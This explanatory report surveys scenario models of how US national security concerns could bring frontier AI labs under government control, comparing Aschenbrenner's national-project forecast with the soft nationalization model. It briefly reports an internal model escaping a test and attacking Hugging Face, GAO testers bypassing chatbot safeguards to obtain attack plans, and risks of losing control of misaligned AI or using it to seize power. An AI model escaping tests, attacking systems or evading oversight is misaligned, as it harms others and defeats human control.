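# Scenario models of how national security concerns could bring US frontier AI under government control

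## What the models predict and the terms they use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these systems and still mostly decide what to train, when to release it and who gets access. In a small literature, researchers trace how security concerns, such as a model that can break into a power grid or a rival state that copies it, could lead the federal government to take over more of these decisions. Some expect a single national project like the wartime Manhattan Project. Others expect soft nationalization, meaning growing government control through separate policy measures, without full ownership. This second group sees total nationalization, in which the government takes full ownership and control of a company or industry, as a last resort.

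### Frontier labs and the worries about them

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their best models change quickly. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, in mid-November Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had two new models. A rule or prediction that names particular models will be out of date within months.

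Cyber attack is the concern with the most public evidence. In the spring, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, who used it to look for vulnerabilities in their own software. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, and some 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. An attacker who found such flaws before defenders fixed them could use them to break in.

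On biological weapons, OpenAI restricted a life-sciences model in April over biosecurity, but a company's caution is weaker evidence than a list of working exploits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, tested whether chatbots could help plan physical attacks. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

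Military planners want the best models for themselves and dislike depending on a supplier who can refuse. They also fear theft. A rival might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or "distill" the model by training a cheaper one on its answers. In July the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese firms over alleged distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Another concern is loss of control, when a system acts outside its developer's instructions. Leicht's August essay *Locked Down* cites an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

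These worries call for different measures. Fear of theft is a reason to tighten security at a lab, but cyber defenders need broad access to the model that officials would like to restrict.

### Who acts in Washington

No single office decides about frontier AI, so a model in which "the government" acts has to specify which part of it.

The White House has led federal action on AI in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asks labs to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. In October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name follows from a September 29 order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence"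 with "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that this order changes no statute and places no duty on private companies.

The Pentagon, officially the Department of War, is a customer with powers that most customers lack. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company tried to limit military use of its models. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and also protects American government ones, so it has two reasons to want a model that finds software flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites reports from June that the agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

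The Commerce Department administers export controls. In June it used them to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its new Fable 5 model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling access.

Commerce also houses the government's main testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the standards institute NIST. Since the autumn its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often using versions that developers supplied with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head. Two former officials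 told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models, though NIST still lists new guidance from it on preparing for incidents.

Congress controls legislation and funding, powers that are slower to use but more durable. The June order does not create a licensing system, and Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly frustrate any attempt to run one without a plausible statutory basis. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks.

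These bodies compete. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the June order was a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted AI model testing to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A scenario model that leaves out such rivalries may correctly predict the direction of policy but not which policy tool officials will use.

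### What counts as a scenario model

A scenario model describes how one state of affairs could lead to another, with stated causes, order and conditions. A short example is that if a rival steals a frontier model, the Commerce Department will tighten its export orders, and the labs will then accept government security staff to get the orders eased. A scenario model does not have to include a probability. A reader who thinks the theft is unlikely can still judge whether the later steps would follow from it.

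A forecast is a claim that something will happen, made either flatly or with a probability. Leicht makes one about securitization when he writes that "this will happen". Securitization is the process by which officials come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. A forecast can be right even if the forecaster's reasons were wrong, because it covers only the outcome and not how it comes about.

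Policy proposals concern what officials should do. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. That advice could be good even if no president ever follows it, but a scenario model that predicted a president would follow it would have failed. But proposals also tend to include scenarios. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) urges preparation now, partly because a backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Readers can test that causal claim without judging any of the 23 recommendations.

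In a simulation game, people play the president, a lab's chief executive or the Chinese leadership and choose their moves in turn. Each session produces one sequence of events, which depends heavily on who is playing. These games are good for finding steps that a writer working alone would miss. But a session in which the players nationalize a lab is weak evidence of how often real presidents would do so.

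To be usable, a scenario model needs six parts. The table fills them in for the miniature about theft.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A lasting condition that makes control more likely | Rivalry with China |
| Trigger | A single event that moves officials to act | A foreign service copies a lab's model weights |
| Lever | One policy measure that gives the government some control | An export order that limits who may use the model |
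| Indicator | An observable fact that shows whether a step has occurred or is near | Labs advertise jobs that require a security clearance |
| Timeline | The order of the steps and the time between them | Export order within three months, security staff within a year |
| Disproving result | An outcome that the model rules out | Officials confirm the theft, and two years later the labs run security and releases as before |

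Pressures and triggers are easy to confuse. The Cairo Review lists four triggers: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. But military dependence is a pressure, because it builds up over years, contract by contract. The matching trigger would be a lab refusing a request during a crisis. Observers can track the contracts in budget documents, but they would learn of a refusal from the news.

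Gradual models have the greatest need for a result that would disprove them. Washington has taken one AI measure after another this year, and a model that counts each as a step toward control can't be disproved unless it also counts steps back. For example, Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 after weeks of negotiation, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report that draws on CNBC. Leicht thinks officials often partly reverse such moves but that something usually remains in place. That claim would be testable if someone specified beforehand what has to remain, and for how long.

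### Control, its stages and ownership

Government control is the government's power to decide or veto who trains, releases, accesses or uses a frontier system. Writers who expect control to come gradually divide the process into stages, and the Cairo Review's stages are convenient to adapt.

- **Visibility:** the government sees. Labs report training runs, test results or large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI worked at this level, by way of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense.
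- **Conditional permission:** the government can block. Officials may hold up a release, or restrict it to users they trust.
- **Operational integration:** the government directs part of the work, for instance a classified line of development or a share of the lab's computing capacity.
- **Takeover:** the government runs the lab or owns it. Full ownership belongs at this stage because whoever holds all the voting shares can replace the management.

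The scale includes visibility, although it is not yet control in the strict sense, because an official can see everything and still have no say. Different parts of a lab's work can also be at different stages. A lab might build a classified system to Pentagon orders, wait for clearance before it releases a cyber model, and update its consumer chatbot whenever it likes. The stages don't have to occur in order either. With Fable 5, the government's power to block a model had developed ahead of its ability to see what the model could do. The government's own testers were only peripherally involved when officials blocked it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

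Ownership needs a separate measure from control. A share is a claim on a company's value, usually with a vote attached. Shareholders elect directors, who choose the managers who decide what to release. But a shareholder may be unable to influence those decisions if the shares have no votes, the votes are too few, or the shareholder has promised not to use them. Regulators can intervene without owning shares, as the Commerce Department did when it stopped Anthropic's Fable 5.

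A state can therefore own shares in a company without having any say in its decisions, or make all of its decisions without owning shares. A "golden share" falls between these extremes. It is a single share with a veto over major decisions, so it gives the state considerable control with almost no ownership. This distinction matters now because the US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump showed interest in June in public stakes in the leading labs.

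### Three invented cases

If a law put a federal inspector inside every frontier lab, with access to every building and test result but no power to stop anything, she would have full visibility and no control. Even if she found that a new model could write working attacks on hospital networks, the lab would still be free to release it that afternoon. CAISI is in a similar position but has weaker access, because labs submit their models voluntarily. Transformer reported in July that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it. The inspector would have more influence if her reports went directly to someone with a veto. The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed in October, would have a similar effect without adding to the center's legal powers.

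Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. This arrangement is even further from government control, because the companies hire the auditors themselves and none of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives officials a veto.

Suppose no law requires labs to submit new models for a 30-day government review, but every lab has submitted every model for three years. Whether this is control depends on what would happen to a lab that refused. If officials would do nothing, the review gives them visibility. If they would respond with an export order, it is conditional permission. Perfect compliance doesn't show which is true, because labs might also take part for the free testing or to stay on good terms with a large customer. Better evidence would be a threat from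 officials, what happened after a lab refused, or a lab that held back a model against its own judgment.

The arrangement that grew out of the June order looks much like this. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month only to entities the government had vetted, but objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a member of Clayton's force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that do not cooperate, as The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), considered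 it voluntary "in name only".

A White House official has denied this, telling CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that the companies decide the timing and extent of their releases. The administration had still not published the framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in mid-October, so outsiders could not check the rules. Still, a senior official's public threat and a restricted release that the lab disliked are evidence that the arrangement is closer to conditional permission than to visibility. This permission is fragile because it rests on what labs expect officials to do, which a court ruling or a new president could change overnight.

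Finally, the Treasury could buy 10% of a lab in non-voting shares, with no board seat and no side agreement. It would own part of the lab but have no control over it, and it would get no more information than any other investor. If the lab planned a release that the Pentagon opposed, the Treasury could only complain or sell. The stake might even work against control, because officials who profit from a lab's growth have a reason to be lenient with it. A scenario model could still treat the purchase as a step toward takeover, but it would have to include a way for ownership to become control, such as a clause that turns the shares into voting stock in an emergency.

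## A single government project: Aschenbrenner's 2024 scenario

The best-known prediction of a single national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He now runs an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that relies on "lots of speculation and projection", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The chapter on the government is *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner calls its main claim descriptive. He thinks the government will start an AGI project under any administration, and that the open questions are when it starts, which allies join and whether the people running it are competent.

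### From surprise to merger

The scenario starts with commercial success. Aschenbrenner expects that in 2025 or 2026, AI will outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and bring big tech companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, labs train models on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other desk jobs. Each jump convinces more people that AGI is close, first scientists and executives and later officials, much as experiments convinced many doubtful physicists that an atomic bomb was possible.

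Officials in Washington then become alarmed, perhaps by a demonstration that AI can help novices make biological weapons, or by an AI that hacks critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is also fairly likely to help trigger the final decision. He does not specify which office would make it.

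Aschenbrenner bases the speed of the change on the US response to Covid in March 2020. Officials played down the virus for weeks, and then the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the reaction to AI to be just as late, crude and large. The analogy is reasonable evidence that Washington can spend quickly once a threat looks close, but poor evidence of what form the response would take, because the government signed contracts with vaccine makers in 2020 rather than merging them.

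The project starts between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar cluster is built at record speed. Aschenbrenner allows for formal nationalization but expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Or the labs might agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), as they made commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would have to provide trillions of dollars, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

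Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the project. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. By 2028 or 2029 the project's AI systems would be improving AI fast enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", and by 2030 the project would have superintelligence. After the most dangerous period, companies would return to civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

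So many arrangements would count as "The Project" that the prediction could be hard to disprove. An ordinary defense contract can't be enough, since the Pentagon already buys from the labs. The scenario is distinct because the leading labs stop competing and the government has final command. That counts as takeover on the scale of stages, even if private investors keep all their shares. The prediction would be wrong if several labs were still deciding separately what to train in 2029.

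### Three premises and their weak points

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the premise that superintelligence determines military power. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2024) summary, he argues in an earlier chapter that superintelligence also determines economic power.

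Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for such an advantage. The jump in military capability has to be sudden, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one, and it has to destroy a nuclear power's ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second condition would be met, because he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, contrast his view with others' fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defense, and they consider the outcome very hard to predict.

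The forecast, though, depends less on whether the premise is true than on whether officials believe it. A government could start a project because it was mistaken about superintelligence, or fail to start one because it ignored a correct warning. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. The project would then happen later than Aschenbrenner predicts, even if he is right about the technology.

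He also argues that private labs cannot keep secrets from a determined state. A RAND study supports him, finding that labs may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, though outsiders have little means of checking this.

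But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research institute Forethought, argues that the government could protect several labs without merging them, by supplying strong security or requiring it. A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it would also have more people and buildings to protect. Katzke and Futerman add that even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

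Aschenbrenner goes too far when he writes that security alone is "in some sense" enough to make a government project necessary. The risk of theft is a good reason to put government security staff inside the labs, but doing so requires no more than operational integration. However, Forethought's researchers say that they are not security experts, and that adequate protection may turn out to be possible only for a single project.

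The last premise is that no government would let a startup hold such a weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He notes that AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, whereas American institutions have kept the military in check for a very long time. Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger would move into the government, where the few people controlling the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

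One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes supports their case. He relies partly on generals to refuse illegal orders, but he observes that a lab's chief would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with the same system might not need the generals either. This is a reason to fear the project but hardly a reason to think it won't happen, since officials who worry about a lab chief's power may be comfortable with their own.

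The premise makes some kind of government control likely, but it doesn't require the labs to merge. The Pentagon buys its bombers from separate companies that compete for contracts. Researchers at Forethought expect heavy government involvement for security reasons and think it could work through contracts and partnerships with several labs. Cheng and Katzke base their rival model, soft nationalization, on a similar objection.

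### The idea spreads

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea. The top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission emphasized public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment plan. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the proposal had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. The dominant aim in Washington was still a general technological lead over China, which the US could pursue without racing to superintelligence.

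According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider audience.

In May 2025, Aschenbrenner's scenario became one of four in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call it the US National Project and base it explicitly on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In this scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, tries to hold other countries back, and races toward systems far smarter than human experts. It could do so by nationalizing developers, backing one favored company, starting its own lab or entering a partnership.

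Their version begins more gradually than Aschenbrenner's. It starts with export controls, government help with security and money for computing infrastructure, and a partnership might later turn into full nationalization. To draw in reluctant labs, officials could offer money, computing power, data and protection, appeal to patriotism, or compel them under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

Barnett and Scher think the government is likely to attempt something of this kind, and they strongly oppose it. They list seven ways it could fail:

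- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- The project provokes a war or mutual sabotage.
- Hardware or software limits stop progress.
- People lose control of a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.
- The resulting AI does not provide a decisive advantage.
- Someone uses it to seize power, or fear of such abuse keeps anyone from using it at all.

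They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, because a single project could keep its models away from terrorists, but they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They would prefer an international system that can halt dangerous AI development.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a legal route to centralization, without taking a position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel companies to accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defense, and the president can control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. A president could use those powers to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training for one government project. Other labs would then be unable to train new frontier models, which would resemble nationalization without a transfer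 of ownership. She warns that people dispute whether this reading is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

She also addresses who would be in charge, which Aschenbrenner considers crucial but leaves open. In her design, a civilian-led board of technical experts would have binding authority. Before the project trained a model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, the staff would have to make a case that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could briefly pause a training run, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could order a halt unilaterally. These rules would make the project safer only if people still obeyed them under the wartime pressure Aschenbrenner expects the project to face.

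The idea reached Congress's advisers and several research groups within a year, but their publications aren't a set of independent forecasts. Barnett and Scher cite both Aschenbrenner and the commission, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites the commission as a sign of where policy may go.

### Would one project work?

Supporters of a single project hope it would end the race between American labs and widen the country's lead over China, giving researchers time to slow down for safety. Forethought doubts that it would widen the lead. Pooling the West's computing power should speed up the project's research, but a larger bureaucracy and the loss of competing approaches would slow it. China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan. The government would also find it politically awkward to pause a project it had set up to win a race.

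They worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and close ties to the White House. Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but they repeatedly stress their uncertainty.

They also reject the idea that economics will force the labs to combine. Rising training costs will reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support a second developer. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

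These arguments have serious replies. China may not have enough chips to speed up much. Regulators may fail to restrain a race among private labs, and a merger could then be the only way to stop it. Despite their opposition, Barnett and Scher accept that halting development would be easier with fewer developers to coordinate. Another essay from the same institute, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, favors a government-led first project if AGI could lead to a world government, but that project would belong to a coalition of democracies under a temporary arrangement.

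Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, then China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers and chip factories. If China can steal the results instead, it has less need to attack, but then the United States gets no lasting lead.

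They see three ways to escape this problem. China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would need. Or China might believe that it could win, but that implies a race so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9.

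That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Aschenbrenner would choose a much higher number, because he thinks victory would give democracies the time to make superintelligence safe and the power to stop its spread. If the payoff exceeded 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that fear can have a similar effect. In one of their examples, the United States goes ahead because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back.

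A Chinese attack is not certain either. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might not work, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was in an intelligence explosion. In October 2026 they wrote that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. If they are right, competition from China, one of the main pressures in Aschenbrenner's scenario, is weaker than he assumed, and an American project meant to beat a Chinese program might prompt China to start one.

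### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Anyone who tracks Aschenbrenner's prediction by searching for "Manhattan Project" would therefore find this order.

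But the order is about using AI for science. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of an integrated AI platform that draws on federal computing power. The University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025) explains that the energy secretary is to use the national laboratories to create a cooperative research system with a "closed-loop" platform for experiments. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment help the AI plan the next. The department must also compile open data, proprietary data and data from federally funded research, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

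The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Crossan and Franco (2025) note in *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance* that it covers national security as well as scientific discovery and energy.

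None of these directions requires a frontier lab to merge with another, move its researchers to a secure site or ask permission to train a model. The Genesis Mission is therefore not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. It could help such a project, since it gives the government experience in running a large AI platform and brings scientific data together. An order that moved frontier training onto federal computers and barred the labs from doing it elsewhere would be a real step toward his scenario.

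Stargate, a private data-center venture involving OpenAI, is close in scale to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Each of those cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would now be roughly $100 billion a year. Investors had committed about that much annually to Stargate, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes the venture as a possible step toward Aschenbrenner's project. But if private investors can pay for clusters of this size, the labs need less government money, and Congress loses one way of bringing them into a national project.

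### Which dates have come due

Aschenbrenner mostly gives ranges of two years or more, so few of his predictions can have failed by December 2026.

| His date | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | Correct on tests of scientific knowledge |
| 2025/26 | AI drives over $100 billion a year in revenue for big tech | Hard to score, because he does not define which revenue counts |
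| Around 2026/27 | Washington becomes alarmed and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | Partly correct |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project is under way at a secure site | Has not happened, but the period has only begun |
| 2027/28 | AI agents widely automate software engineering and other desk jobs | Not yet due |
| 2028/29, then 2030 | Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | Not yet due |

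The first prediction came true early. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed PhD-level experts on advanced science questions. Such tests don't cover everything a researcher does, but Aschenbrenner had predicted only better "raw problem-solving".

Aschenbrenner's prediction about Washington is harder to judge. The commission called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, two years ahead of his schedule, and the orders of June 2026 show that officials now take the risks of frontier models seriously. But the president has publicly emphasized winning. Rendall and colleagues cite his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which is very different from the somber mood that Aschenbrenner described.

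Aschenbrenner predicted what would alarm officials better than he predicted how they would respond. He named autonomous hacking as a possible shock, and the July attack on Hugging Face was an example. He also expected Chinese espionage to cause a scandal. The dispute over distillation is similar, although a rival can distill a model without a spy inside the lab. Officials have so far responded with voluntary testing, an export order and a task force. The labs were still releasing competing models in November.

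## Control by gradual steps: the soft nationalization model

In August 2024, two months after *Situational Awareness* came out, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis published a competing prediction. They considered a new Manhattan Project unrealistic because the frontier AI industry was unlike nuclear research or any industry that a government had nationalized before. It had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and it affected the whole economy. They instead expected "soft nationalization", in which officials would add policy measures one by one as their security worries grew, until the line between regulation and nationalization blurred.

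Cheng and Katzke wanted to predict what the government would do so that people working on AI safety could plan for it, and they endorse none of the measures they describe. They acknowledge in a footnote that Aschenbrenner allows for defense contracts and voluntary agreements, so they differ from him partly in emphasis. They disagree most over what happens to the labs. In "The Project", the leading labs stop competing, whereas under soft nationalization they mostly stay privately owned and keep competing while officials gain a say in more and more of what they do.

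### The argument

Cheng and Katzke base their prediction on four statements, which they call observations:

1. Private American labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities.
2. Advanced AI will have large effects on national security and the global balance of power.
3. The US government gives high priority to staying ahead of its rivals, especially China, in military strength and technology.
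4. The government will therefore take more control over the labs where national security is at stake.

The statement about growing control is really the conclusion, and it does not follow from the others alone. If competition between private companies keeps the United States ahead, officials could protect the lead by leaving the labs alone. Cheng and Katzke use the same belief about competition to explain why officials would avoid total nationalization.

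The argument depends on a lab's interests at some point diverging from the government's. A lab might sell to a customer that officials distrust, turn down military work, or release a model that finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. In such cases the lab's commercial success no longer serves national security, and officials have a reason to step in. This would also explain why government control should arrive first in cyber and military work and much later, if ever, in consumer chatbots.

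Cheng and Katzke cite the Biden administration's 2022 export controls on advanced chips as evidence that the process had begun. Those controls show that Washington will restrict sales for security reasons. But they limit what companies may ship abroad and don't restrict a lab's decisions about its own models, so they only modestly support a prediction about the labs.

Cheng and Katzke's argument leads them to predict that the government will not slow frontier AI unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. It might still restrict particular uses with high risk and little advantage. A general pause imposed by Washington on American labs alone would contradict the prediction.

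### Why the government would stop short of ownership

Cheng and Katzke think total nationalization is unlikely. They expect officials to fear that a takeover would weaken the country's technological lead by removing competitors, reducing incentives and leaving fewer approaches to building AI. They also argue that American policymakers have relied increasingly on private companies since the 1980s, so nationalizing such an important industry would take "a massive ideological shift". But policymakers' beliefs can change, and the government's stake in Intel shows that a Republican administration is willing to own part of a strategic company, although buying some shares gives the government far less control than running a lab would.

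They also expect enormous legal and financial obstacles. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. Many takeover scenarios would have to include Nvidia, which made about 80% of AI chips and was worth $3 trillion. Shareholders would fight in court and in Congress. These obstacles are greater for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which officials could take over without dismantling a larger company. The obstacles also matter less if the government doesn't buy anything. Under the legal route that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a president would reserve the computing power for one project, and shareholders would keep their shares.

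The remaining reason is that less drastic measures would be enough. Cheng and Katzke think the government can meet its security needs "in nearly all scenarios" by combining policy levers, and would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. The whole model depends on this claim, and they support it mainly by showing how many levers there are.

### Thirteen groups of levers

They sort the levers into thirteen groups, each ordered mostly from ordinary regulation toward direct control. The table gives the two ends of each group.

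| Group | Mildest option | Strongest option |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Officials approve or appoint key executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Key labs or teams join a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on research above a set threshold |
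| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency is the sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | A federal agency decides all uses |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | The government owns or manages major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Key staff work for the government, by conscription if necessary |
| Research | Classification of some findings | The government owns the intellectual property |
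| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Government agencies attack the lab's systems to test them |
| Containment | Isolated environments for testing | A federal agency can switch a system off |
| Shareholding | Minority stake, for example 10–25% | Full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns, or compulsory profit-sharing |

Most of these options have precedents elsewhere in American government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading. Conscripting researchers is an exception, and Cheng and Katzke call it unprecedented.

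The strongest options differ greatly in how much control they give the government. A lab that passes a government security audit can still release whatever it likes, but a lab that loses its computing clusters to the government can't train anything without permission. The stage a lever belongs to is therefore a better guide to how much control officials have than the number of levers they have used. Reporting duties provide visibility, licenses and customer approvals create conditional permission, clearances and military partnerships lead to operational integration, and appointed executives and full buyouts amount to takeover. The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 closely resembles the customer blacklists in the 2024 list, which would bar categories of foreign users.

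The list's breadth is a problem for the prediction. One reader commented that most American industries are subject to plenty of regulation without being soft nationalized, and that a government contract or some oversight should not count. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label does not fit many of the measures individually. The same reader warned that people who would accept monitoring might object to it if someone called it nationalization.

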